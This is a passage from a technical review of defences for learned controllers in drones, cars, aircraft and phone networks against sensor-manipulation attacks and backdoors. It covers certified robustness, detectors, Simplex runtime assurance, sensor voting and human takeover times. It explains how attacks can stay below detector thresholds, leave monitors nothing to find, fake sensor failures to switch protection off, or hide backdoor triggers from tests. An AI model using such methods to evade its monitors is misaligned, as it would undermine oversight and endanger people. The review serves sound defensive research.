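where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and ε is the total size of the attack, defined as the square root of the sum of all squared changes during the episode. The proof allows the attacker to choose each change after seeing the results of earlier ones. The paper also shows that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions about the task.

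Suppose a drone completes its route in 95 percent of clean runs with σ = 0.2. The certificate guarantees a completion rate of at least 74 percent under attacks of total size 0.2, but only 36 percent under attacks twice that size.

Applying the formula to several levels of return gives a lower bound on the average return. If 80 percent of clean runs earn 100 points, 15 percent earn 50, and 5 percent earn nothing, the clean average is 87.5. At ε = σ, the formula guarantees that at least 74 percent of runs earn 50 points or more and at least 44 percent earn 100, so the certified average is about 59.

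A policy with a high average return can still have a few disastrous flights. *CROP* (2021) therefore also certifies percentiles, such as a return that the policy reaches in at least 90 percent of episodes. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies the average return when an attacker changes either the observations or the actions. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies so that the certificate covers larger perturbations.

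The main weakness of the episode certificate is that its budget covers the whole episode. An attacker who changes each of 300 observations by 0.05 makes a total change of size 0.87 (0.05 × √300). In the drone example, the guaranteed success rate then falls to 0.4 percent. Restoring it to 74 percent would take noise with σ = 0.87, about 17 times the size of each change. The drone would have to fly with that noise all the time and probably couldn't still complete 95 percent of its routes, which would lower both *p* and the guaranteed rate.

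The value of *p* also comes from test runs, usually in a simulator. The proof does not account for differences between a real drone and the simulated one.

### How the gain shrinks with the budget

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested two defenses, randomized smoothing and training against a learned attacker, at per-step attack budgets of 0.05 and 0.2. They report that smoothing improved performance under attack by an average of 61 percent at the smaller budget but only 15 percent at the larger one. Training against a learned attacker improved it by 10 percent at the smaller budget and 8 percent at the larger one.

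The paper gives the smaller budget first as 0.02 and then as 0.05, which is probably correct because it also appears in the appendix. The 61 percent reported for smoothing at this budget is also doubtful. The appendix table lists damage on a scale where higher numbers are worse for the controller. Against a learned attacker, smoothing reduced damage by 35 points at the smaller budget (from 85 to 50) and by 15 at the larger one (from 87 to 72), while adversarial training reduced it by 10 and 8 points. All of these reductions match the percentages in the main text except the 35, which should match the 61. The only difference of 61 in the table is for another attack, for which damage rose from 3 to 64 when smoothing was on. Whichever figure is right, smoothing helped much less against the learned attacker at the larger budget.

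Larger perturbations were easier to detect. For the standard attacks, the detector flagged between 76 and 100 percent of episodes at a perturbation budget of 0.05, depending on the task and attack, and more than 95 percent at 0.2. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore suggest using robust policies against small perturbations and detection against large ones.

### Must robustness cost performance?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that a policy can be robust without performing worse when there is no attack. They assume that a false observation never changes which action is best. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal without an attack is also optimal under attack, provided that it chooses the best action at every observation the attacker can produce.

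Ordinary training doesn't make a policy robust because it reduces the average error in the learned values. If 999 observations have an error of 0.01 and one has an error of 5, the average error is only 0.015, but an attacker will look for the one bad observation. Li and colleagues therefore train policies to reduce the largest error (the "infinity measurement error"). Calculating the true maximum is impractical for a large network, so they use an approximation. They report that their policies outperform those from earlier methods in Atari games and simulated robots, both with and without attacks.

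The assumption fails wherever a small change in the observation changes the best action. Li and colleagues argue that such states make up almost none of the states in complex tasks, but a controller may spend most of its time in them. The drone's best action changes from climbing to sinking at ten metres, where it is supposed to hover. A one-centimetre error there does little harm, since the drone ends up about a centimetre off. With a budget of two metres, the assumption fails for a wide band of heights and the errors matter.

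A controller can earn high reward under attack and still be unsafe. Some controllers are trained with a separate limit on dangerous behaviour, such as speeding or leaving a lane. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that false observations could make such controllers break their limits while the task reward stayed high. A smoothness penalty reduced the violations but could lower normal performance, and adversarial training protected the controllers inconsistently. Robustness tests therefore need to measure safety violations as well as reward.

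### Protecting a controller without retraining it

An operator who has bought a sealed controller can't retrain it but can filter its input. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, pass every observation through three filters and average the results. One filter adds random noise, one is an autoencoder, and one keeps only the main directions in which clean observations vary. Because the filters always run, the system doesn't need to detect attacks.

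In a simulated motorway task, the attack raised the collision rate from 3 to 50 percent. Each filter alone reduced it to about 25 percent, and averaging all three reduced it to 9 percent. The reward recovered from 5.87 to 18.38, compared with 30.63 without an attack. In a simpler merging task, the combined filters restored almost all of the reward.

These results are preliminary. Mohan and colleagues tested one single-step attack, which they calculated for the policy alone. An attacker who knows about the filters could include them in the calculation. The result tables also omit the score with the filters on and no attack, so the filters' effect on normal driving is unknown.

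*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2020) combines a detector with a second policy that takes over when the detector flags a dangerous state, so the method is partly detection and partly fallback. The study covered black-box controllers for several robots and a simulated F-16, which had to stay level and within its flight limits. The perturbations slightly changed the aircraft's actual state, as turbulence might, rather than only falsifying its readings.

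Random changes of this kind caused a safety violation in 0.01 percent of simulated F-16 flights, and a directed search for bad states raised this to 2.6 percent. The defence prevented 96.4 percent of the violations the search found. Average performance across all the tasks differed from that of the unprotected controllers by 5.78 percent.

Xiong and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controllers. It found 97 percent fewer unsafe states for the F-16 but only 23 percent fewer for a simulated humanoid, even though the defence had stopped 92 percent of the original attacks on the humanoid. The high success rate against known attacks was therefore a poor predictor of how well the humanoid would withstand new ones. The researchers also note that the method offers no provable guarantee, partly because no action can save a robot that is already certain to fall.

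### What remains for the detector

A robust policy is the better defence against small, frequent perturbations. It responds without delay, and a valid certificate covers any perturbation within the budget, even if the attack is new or well disguised. Detection is better suited to large perturbations, because a policy can't ignore big differences between observations and still do its job.

A large, well-disguised attack can defeat both a robust policy and a detector. A perfect illusory attack, for example, can alter observations more than any useful policy could withstand and still leave the detector nothing to find. Robustness to altered observations also doesn't protect against an opponent whose strange behaviour the sensors report correctly, or against someone who changes the commands after they leave the controller.

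With a robust policy, the detector no longer has to catch every small deviation. Suppose the drone's normal prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. At ten decisions a second, an alarm threshold of 28 centimetres gives a false alarm about every 20 seconds. If the policy can tolerate errors of up to half a metre, the operator can raise the threshold to 50 centimetres, and false alarms occur about two days apart. Real sensors produce more extreme errors than a bell curve predicts, so the improvement would probably be smaller, but still large.

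The higher threshold also helps an attacker who increases the error gradually, because the error can reach two metres without an alarm in about five steps, compared with about eight at the lower threshold.

Robust training can also remove the evidence that some detectors use. AD3 and visual foresight measure changes in the policy's actions or action probabilities, so they have little to detect if a robust policy barely reacts to a false observation. The attack then does little harm, but the operator doesn't learn that someone has access to the sensor data and may be preparing a larger attack. A detector that examines the observations could still give that warning. The operator would also have to recalibrate the curvature test, because smoothness training changes the shape of the policy's output.

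Tests should therefore cover the policy and the detector together. Separate tests could miss what may be the most dangerous attack on the combination, one that exceeds the policy's budget but stays below the detector's threshold. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that researchers still need to develop further defences, including robust policies that incorporate detectors.

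## Redundant sensors and fallback controllers

Runtime assurance limits the harm a learned controller can do if it fails during an attack despite detection and robust training. A monitor tracks the plant and switches control to a simpler, verified controller when the plant nears an unsafe state.

A system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), saved an F-16 student pilot in May 2016. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the student passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

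Auto GCAS acted because it predicted a collision, with no information about why the jet was diving. A monitor for a learned controller also looks for physical danger, and it reacts the same way whether the cause is a backdoor, a hostile opponent or a badly trained policy. Most of an attack detector's alarms are false because attacks are rare, but that rarity matters much less for a monitor that doesn't have to identify attacks.

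Unnecessary interventions do harm. Hobbs and colleagues report that, according to one pilot, a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They counted an intervention as a nuisance unless it came in the last 1.5 seconds in which the aircraft could still avoid a collision.

### The Simplex architecture

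Many of these systems follow the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s. A primary controller, which can be a person or a neural network, does the normal work. A fallback controller performs less well but keeps the plant safe. A monitor checks whether the plant is about to violate a safety limit, and decision logic chooses which controller's commands reach the plant. Engineers verify everything except the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification doesn't get harder when the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when its policy changes.

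*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, still bases its protection during operation on Simplex because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible.

The guarantee covers only faults in the primary controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the decision logic run correctly. Both therefore need their own protection from attackers, such as a separate computer that the learned controller can't write to. Attackers have targeted such components before, as when Stuxnet infected the protection controllers at Natanz.

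### Why the switch must come before the boundary

Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the fallback is full braking at 8 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

d = v² / 2a = 20² / 16 = 25 metres

The *safe set* contains every state in which the car hasn't hit the wall. The car is still in the safe set when it is one metre from the wall at 72 km/h, although a crash is certain. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback can keep the car safe, which at this speed means 25 metres or more from the wall. Al-Eryani (2026) says in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that engineers often confuse the two sets, and that a monitor built on this mistake always switches to the fallback too late.

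The *trigger set*, despite its name, contains the states in which the monitor does not switch to the fallback controller. It has to be smaller than the recoverable set because the car keeps moving between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. At 26 metres from the wall, the car can still stop. If the monitor waits for one more check, the car may be 24 metres away and need 25.8 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 19 km/h. The monitor therefore has to switch at 27.8 metres. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common technique is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one time step.

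If the road may be wet and the designer can count on only half the braking power, the switching distance grows to about 54 metres, even when the road is dry. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mobile robots that reduces this excess caution by calculating the recoverable region for the current conditions and choosing among several fallbacks. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when the primary controller had learned by imitation.

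To account for moving obstacles, the cars in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) repeatedly calculate the regions that they and their opponents could reach in the next few moments. If a car's region overlaps an obstacle or an opponent's region, the fallback controller takes over.

The fallback can be hard to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that verification with checks during operation. In such designs, the fallback computes a complete plan for reaching safety, and software tests it before accepting it. If a new plan fails the test, the plant can follow the last one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues used their method to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s whose neural network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

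The designer must also decide when to return control. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the flight path is clear. Some monitors return control as soon as the plant is back inside its limits. During a long attack, this would put the manipulated policy back in control of the plant.

### Blocking single actions

Shielding is a variant for controllers that choose from a list of actions. It blocks individual unsafe actions and leaves the policy in control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposed two versions. In one, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. In the other, the policy can choose any action, and the shield replaces it only if it is unsafe.

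In this example, the drone can climb one metre, hold its height or sink one metre each turn, and it must never drop below two metres. A gust may push it down by one extra metre in any turn. At two metres, the shield permits only "climb", which keeps the drone at two metres even if there is a gust. At three metres it permits "climb" and "hold", and from four metres upwards it permits all three actions.

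Calculating this list requires a model of how the plant responds. The 2017 paper assumes the environment is a Markov decision process and the designer has a simplified model of it, which lets the designer plan for the worst case. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that calculates a shield once, before training starts. In one of its grid worlds, an adversary chases the agent, and the shield is designed for an adversary that always makes its best move. Such a shield could defend against adversarial policies, provided the model covers everything the opponent can physically do.

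### Runtime assurance in flight

The strongest recent evidence from a real aircraft comes from the X-62A, the modified F-16 that also flew the AI intercepts. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system called Guardrails on the aircraft during five flights in September 2024. Guardrails continually predicts what a backup manoeuvre would achieve from the current state. As the aircraft nears a limit, the system gradually mixes more of that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands instead of switching abruptly.

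The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, Guardrails had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. In other tests, the pilot flew at the edge of forbidden airspace and rolled towards it. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, and the jet stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace.

It didn't hold every limit exactly. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real control surfaces respond in more complicated ways than they do in the model. The jet also bounced gently near the altitude limits. Singletary and colleagues stress that the guarantees depend on the simplified model.

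These flights are good evidence that a monitor can contain deliberately bad commands, like those a manipulated policy produces. But the primary controller was a human pilot, who gave those commands through the stick. The tests didn't include false sensor readings, which would have affected Guardrails as well.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, from the standards body ASTM. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, guidance from aviation regulators places learned components in a development process with independent verification. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still working on a joint process standard.

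### How many false sensors a monitor can tolerate

All the guarantees above depend on the monitor having the true state. If an attacker adds ten metres to the car's distance reading, the monitor switches at a true distance of 17.8 metres instead of 27.8, and the car hits the wall at 39 km/h even though the brakes work perfectly. If the drone's altimeter reads two metres too high, it reports four metres when the true height is two, and the shield lets the drone sink.

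Watermarks and residual tests can expose some false readings, but the monitor still needs a true state to act on. The simplest way to get one is to take a majority vote among identical sensors. If an attacker controls one of three altimeters, the other two outvote it. If the attacker controls two of four, two may read ten metres and the other two twelve, and the readings alone don't show which pair is correct. Outvoting *q* corrupted sensors takes 2*q* + 1 sensors in total, so that the uncorrupted ones are in the majority.

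Most plants have different kinds of sensor, so counting them isn't enough to tell whether they can determine the plant's state. A plant is *observable* if its measurements over time, together with the commands, determine its complete state. The drone's state is its height and vertical speed. One altimeter is enough to determine both, because successive heights reveal the speed. A vertical speed sensor alone can't determine the height, because it reads zero whether the drone is hovering at five metres or fifty.

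Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study how to recover the state of a linear plant when some of its sensors are corrupted. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a plant *s*-sparse observable if it remains observable after any *s* sensors are removed. They prove that the state can be recovered despite *q* corrupted sensors if and only if the plant is 2*q*-sparse observable.

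A drone with five altimeters stays observable after losing any four, so it tolerates two corrupted sensors. A drone with three altimeters and two speed sensors tolerates only one, because losing all three altimeters would leave its height unknown, and adding ten more speed sensors wouldn't change that.

Shoukry and Tabuada also show that no arrangement works once half or more of the sensors are corrupted. Their proof assumes that the attacker holds the same sensors throughout. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives the usual justification, that taking over a sensor takes time and an attacker who has one is likely to keep it. Exact recovery also requires noise-free measurements, as *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) makes clear.

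### The condition for a safe switch

Al-Eryani applies this condition to runtime assurance in a single-author preprint. His theorem concerns a monitor that never interrupts the learned controller while the plant is inside its trigger set. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against an attacker who controls *q* measurement channels if and only if the plant remains observable after any 2*q* channels are removed.

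Without the restriction on interruptions, a monitor could trivially ensure safety by always running the fallback controller. It would need no sensors, but the learned controller would serve no purpose.

The theorem assumes a linear plant with a known model, noise-free measurements, and instantaneous switching. The attacker can put any values on a fixed set of *q* channels and can influence the learned controller, but cannot alter the plant.

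One direction of the proof is short. If the plant stays observable no matter which 2*q* channels are removed, the monitor can compute the true state despite the attack, and the ordinary Simplex argument then applies.

For the other direction, suppose that some 2*q* channels are indispensable. Then some harmless history and some history that ends outside the safe set have true measurements that differ only on those channels. Divide the channels into two groups of *q*. The monitor may receive readings that match the harmless history on the first group and the dangerous history on the second. An attacker who controls the first group could produce these readings during the dangerous history, and an attacker who controls the second could produce them during the harmless one. The monitor therefore has to respond the same way in both cases. If it does not switch, it misses the dangerous history,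 and if it does, it interrupts a plant that never left its trigger set.

This direction also requires the assumption that the learned controller can steer the plant along the dangerous history. In some of Al-Eryani's test cases, the controller had too few actuators to do this, so the theorem doesn't prove that the plant is at risk.

The two histories have identical readings, so no monitor can tell them apart, as with a perfect illusory attack. Al-Eryani's attacker, however, needs only some of the channels.

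### A network of six cells

Al-Eryani's example is a simulated mobile phone network with six cells in a ring, where each cell is the area one antenna serves. A learned policy shifts load between cells, and load also spreads to neighbouring cells by itself. The monitor has eight channels. Six carry load estimates based on phone reports, which an attacker with enough phones could manipulate. The other two carry readings from counters inside the base stations, which phones cannot forge.

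The monitor has to determine only which side of the safety limit the network is on, which doesn't always require the complete state. The number of corrupted channels it can tolerate therefore depends on how the operator defines safety.

| The network is unsafe if there is too much load in | Corrupted channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| any of the six cells | 1 |
| one particular cell | 2 |
| either of two opposite cells | 2 |
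| any of three cells, neighbouring or alternating | 1 |
| the network as a whole | 3 |

The last definition allows the most corruption because many hidden changes only move load between cells, leaving the total unchanged, so the monitor can ignore them. But an operator shouldn't adopt this definition just to get a better number, since a network with a normal total can still have one badly overloaded cell.

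Across 32 simulated networks of different shapes, defining safety by total load raised the tolerable number in 78 percent of cases. It never helped in networks whose cells form a one-way chain.

These limits apply when the attacker can corrupt any channel, including the counters. If the attacker can reach only the phone reports, the limit depends on whether the counters alone reveal the complete state. Three counters do, so the monitor can ignore the phones and tolerate corruption of all six phone channels, rather than the two channels it could tolerate if the attacker could choose any channel. With the original two counters, the limit is one channel in both cases.

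The position of the counters also affects how much corruption they tolerate. The two original counters are in opposite cells. If one side of the ring has too much load and the other has too little by the same amount, the effects cancel in those cells and both counters show normal load. Two counters in neighbouring cells don't have this blind spot, and Al-Eryani finds that they tolerate more corruption. He warns that a different arrangement could work better in another network, so operators should calculate the best positions instead of just spreading the sensors out.

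### Safety at the price of availability

Al-Eryani then compared five monitors while an attacker corrupted two channels, one more than the network tolerates when every cell counts. The measurements had no noise, and a load of 1 counted as an overload.

| Monitor | Switched to fallback | Highest load | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one state that fits the readings, chosen by the attacker | Never | 52.9 | From step 16 |
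| Uses the best average fit to all readings | Step 14 | 0.77 | None |
| Switches as soon as the readings leave any doubt | Step 5 | 0.23 | None |
| Switches when any state that fits the readings is outside the trigger set | Step 13 | 0.58 | None |
| Same rule, but applied to an outdated estimate | Step 18 | 18.5 | From step 16 |

The first monitor lost control completely. The load reached 52.9 while the monitor's own estimate of it kept falling. The exact figure means little, because the linear model has no upper limit and a real cell would block calls.

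Al-Eryani recommends the rule in the fourth row. The true state is always among those that fit the readings, so the monitor switches in time without reacting to every disagreement. This holds only if the monitor allows for at least as many corrupted channels as the attacker has. The last row applies the same rule without correcting for delay. The correction is needed because the monitor uses a series of readings to calculate the state at the start of the series, and must then project that estimate forward to the present.

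The three monitors that prevented an overload would also have switched to the fallback at the same steps in the harmless history, because the readings would have been identical. Their safety therefore comes with needless interruptions. An attacker who can drive the load towards the trigger can force the fallback at will, and no monitor limited to these channels can prevent that.

How much this matters depends on the fallback. A phone network that returns to a fixed rule for sharing load becomes less efficient but still carries calls. A fallback that stops a vehicle would count as a success for SABER's red team. A military designer may prefer a fallback that can finish the mission, even if slowly.

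Noise causes further interruptions. Let *v* be the largest total noise in the readings that the monitor uses. Let the margin γ measure how strongly the readings respond to a change in the safety-relevant load after the loss of the worst 2*q* channels. Two states that fit the same readings can then differ in that load by at most

D = 2v / γ

The monitor avoids needless switches only if the trigger is at least *D* above the highest load at which the learned controller should be free to work. In Al-Eryani's example, γ is 0.913, the controller should be free up to a load of 0.2, and the trigger is at 0.3. Noise of 0.03 gives a *D* of 0.066, which is less than the gap of 0.1. Noise of 0.1 gives a *D* of 0.22, which exceeds the gap, so the monitor may interrupt a healthy network.

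An operator can also overestimate the protection. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the simulated network, an error of 0.14 percent raised the calculated limit from one corrupted channel to three. The blind spots depend on the exact symmetry of the ring, so a tiny error removes them from the calculation even though the real sensors still register almost nothing there. He therefore counts a change as visible only if its margin exceeds a stated minimum. With a minimum of 0.001, the fitted model gave the correct limit of one.

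Model errors hamper the attacker as well. In 400 trials with a 1 percent error in the attacker's model, the false readings left a detectable trace 92 percent of the time. With a half-percent error, they did so 76 percent of the time.

A fallback can also be too weak even when the monitor has perfect information. In another simulation, the attacker's phones created real extra traffic, so every reading was true. The monitor switched to the fallback correctly, and the network stayed safe with up to two additional sessions per period but not with five. Adversarial policies pose the same problem for physical machines, since a fallback can recover only from what the machine's brakes or engines can overcome.

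These limits are not reliable enough to apply directly to a car or a drone, because the model is linear, nearly all the results come from small simulated networks, and Al-Eryani had not yet released his code when he wrote the preprint. He claims only the mechanisms, not the exact numbers. The 2*q* condition deserves more confidence because it rests on earlier work on state recovery, and the impossibility argument is short enough to check by hand.

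### Copies that fail together

Voting works only if the attacker has to corrupt each sensor separately. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of corrupting any one of three altimeters, and the attempts are independent, the chance of corrupting at least two is 2.8 percent. If all three run the same faulty software, a method that works on one works on all of them, and the chance stays at 10 percent. Similarly, a nearby transmitter that imitates the satellites can make five satellite receivers on one aircraft report the same wrong position.

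Three identical policies that receive the same altered image all make the same mistake, and they can outvote a policy that doesn't. Policies trained separately may also fail together, since an attack calculated for one often works on another.

Agreement between controllers is weak evidence that they are right. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scores five software agents by how well their messages match. When one agent was wrong, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When false measurements misled the agents consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even though the network left its safe set. The attacker could reach every channel that supplied the monitor's inputs, so the monitor could not tolerate any corruption.

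The usual remedy is diverse redundancy, which means using components that do the same job in different ways. A drone could measure its height by air pressure, radar and satellite, and a method that falsifies one reading would probably not falsify the others. *GURU*, citing work by Liu and Ma, reports that among shared-cause failures in nuclear plants' digital control systems, the main concern is software faults present in every identical copy, and that diverse design is the established defence. That experience comes from accidental faults. Diversity probably helps less against attacks, because an attacker can look for whatever the different designs still share, such as a data cable or supplier.

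The fallback controller should also differ from the learned controller, especially in the sensors it needs. A car's fallback can be full braking, which doesn't need a distance reading, so a false distance can delay the fallback but can't misdirect it. An aircraft has no equally simple option. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) needs the aircraft's orientation to pull up, and with a false reading it could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

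The protection system checks the systems it depends on and stays inactive if one of them fails. This design is sensible for accidental faults, but an attacker who can fake such a failure could turn the protection off. A second attitude sensor of a different design would let the system keep working if it can tell which sensor is correct.

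## Human oversight in civil and military use

After a fallback controller has taken over, someone has to decide when to return control of the plant to the learned controller. Many rules also require that a person be able to stop the learned controller while it is running. Whether that helps depends on what the person does and how fast the control loop runs.

A person can oversee a controller in three roles. An approver must agree to each action before the controller carries it out (often called "human in the loop"). A supervisor lets the controller act and intervenes if something looks wrong ("human on the loop"). A reviewer examines the records afterwards.

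Having a person approve every control action is impractical. If a controller makes ten decisions a second and a person needs two seconds to judge one, the person can check only one in 20. In practice, people approve larger steps. A pilot might approve the interception of a particular aircraft, after which the controller makes 1,800 decisions in three minutes. An attacker who alters the sensor data during those three minutes can influence the decisions without needing the pilot's approval.

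### How long it takes to take over

A supervisor can prevent harm only if

t(detect) + t(alarm) + t(understand) + t(take over) + t(plant) < t(harm)

The terms on the left are the times needed for the detector to gather evidence, for the person to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and take the controls, and for the plant to respond. The term on the right is the time from the start of the attack to the damage.

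The best measurements of how quickly people take over from an automated system come from driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at about 70 miles per hour, with no emergency. The median takeover time was about four and a half seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about six seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds.

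The table applies the shorter median to a car travelling at 108 km/h. It uses the Pong backdoor detector with CUSUM, set to the threshold at which it takes seven steps on average to raise an alarm. The division of the four and a half seconds into three stages is only illustrative.

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Detector gathers evidence | 0.7 s | 21 m |
| Driver notices the alarm | 0.5 s | 15 m |
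| Driver works out what is wrong | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| Driver takes the controls and brakes | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 3.75 s | 56 m |
| Total | 8.95 s | 212 m |

If the car braked automatically when the alarm sounded, it would stop after 77 metres. The manipulated policy makes 52 decisions before the driver has control. As few as seven bad decisions were enough to lose an Atari game.

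In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with less warning decided sooner but generally made worse decisions. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking the wheel.

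The drivers in these studies only had to take over. A person responding to an alarm about manipulation also has to work out which instruments to trust, so their response probably takes longer.

For a building controller that acts once an hour, the human delay hardly matters.

### Trusting the detector too much or too little

People who work with an automated aid tend to rely on it instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an aid that announced most events but missed a few. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97 percent of the same events.

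Adding a detector can therefore make detection worse. Suppose the detector catches 63 percent of attacks, the average that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen measured against their strongest adaptive attack, and the operator responds to every alarm. If the operator notices 59 percent of the attacks that the detector misses, the two together catch about 85 percent, fewer than the 97 percent that an operator would notice without a detector. The comparison applies only to attacks that people can see on their instruments, and nobody would notice a change of 0.003 per pixel.

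Frequent false alarms can make people slower to respond. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the alarms of 461 intensive care patients over 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89 percent were false. In a children's hospital, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had set off many alarms requiring no action in the previous two hours.

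In laboratory experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most people matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. If only one in 450 of a detector's alarms were real, an operator who did this would ignore nearly all of them, including nearly all the real ones.

The problem grows when one person supervises several machines. At the slowest setting of the Pong detector, each machine produces a false alarm about every 19.5 hours, so a person supervising 20 machines receives about one an hour and can investigate them all. At the setting in the driving table, each machine produces one every 15 minutes, so the same supervisor receives one every 45 seconds.

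### Safety pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is probably the best-documented case of people supervising learning agents in a fast, dangerous machine. It is a two-seat F-16D that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft and run experimental control software. According to Army Recognition, the AI directly commanded the control surfaces and thrust in one series of missile-evasion tests.

In early December 2022, four companies flew AI agents on the X-62A for DARPA over a 17-hour period (Trimble, *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*). In 2023 the aircraft took part in what Kohler calls the first dogfight between a human and an AI (*X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*). In 2024 an agent flew Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

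Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI on their own authority, according to Particle News. When DARPA and the Air Force announced the dogfights in April 2024, they said that the pilots had never needed to, and that the aircraft had come within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two aircraft closing head-on at that speed cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have had almost no chance to stop an agent that turned towards the other jet at that distance.

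The aircraft therefore also needs automatic limits. The Guardrails flights in 2024 tested such limits against a human pilot's commands. According to the Air Force statement in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the HAVE HOLIDAYS programme tested improved safety rules in April 2026 that were meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. The programme also installed an agent from an outside supplier. This is when a buyer would most want to check for a backdoor, but the statement doesn't mention such a check.

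A parallel programme, HAVE HEAT, produced the 27 intercepts with live infrared data. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) identifies two people leaving for one of the missions as the Test Pilot School's director of research and the commander of a flight test squadron. Lockheed Martin reports successful intercepts of a live T-38 jet but does not give the number of times anyone disengaged the agent or a limit took effect.

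Supervision like this can reveal manipulation that makes an aircraft fly strangely. If the agent rolled towards the ground, a pilot would notice, and the automatic limits might respond sooner. A false infrared track is harder to notice. Once the T-38 is close enough to see, the pilot can compare its position with the track, but at long range the pilot may have only the same false data as the agent. A missed intercept could then look like a mistake by a badly trained policy. After landing, engineers could find the error by comparing the track with the T-38's own position record.

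The tests would not reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appeared. Even if all 27 test intercepts went perfectly, the agent could still fail in up to about 10 percent of similar intercepts (at 95 percent confidence). That figure doesn't cover conditions missing from the tests, such as an enemy showing the trigger in combat.

The X-62A is now getting a radar, more sensors and computing power, and a modern data link. These upgrades give agents more information, but also add inputs that an attacker could try to alter. Work has also moved to F-16s converted for AI agents, as Stassis reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (2026). DARPA describes these as standard aircraft from the operational fleet, whereas the X-62A is one of a kind.

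### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of "high-risk" systems to make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Those categories cover altered observations and most backdoors. The Act sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate, so those limits have to come from technical standards and the provider's own assessment.

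Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to spot anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the system, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, but the article doesn't require proof that a person can do this in time.

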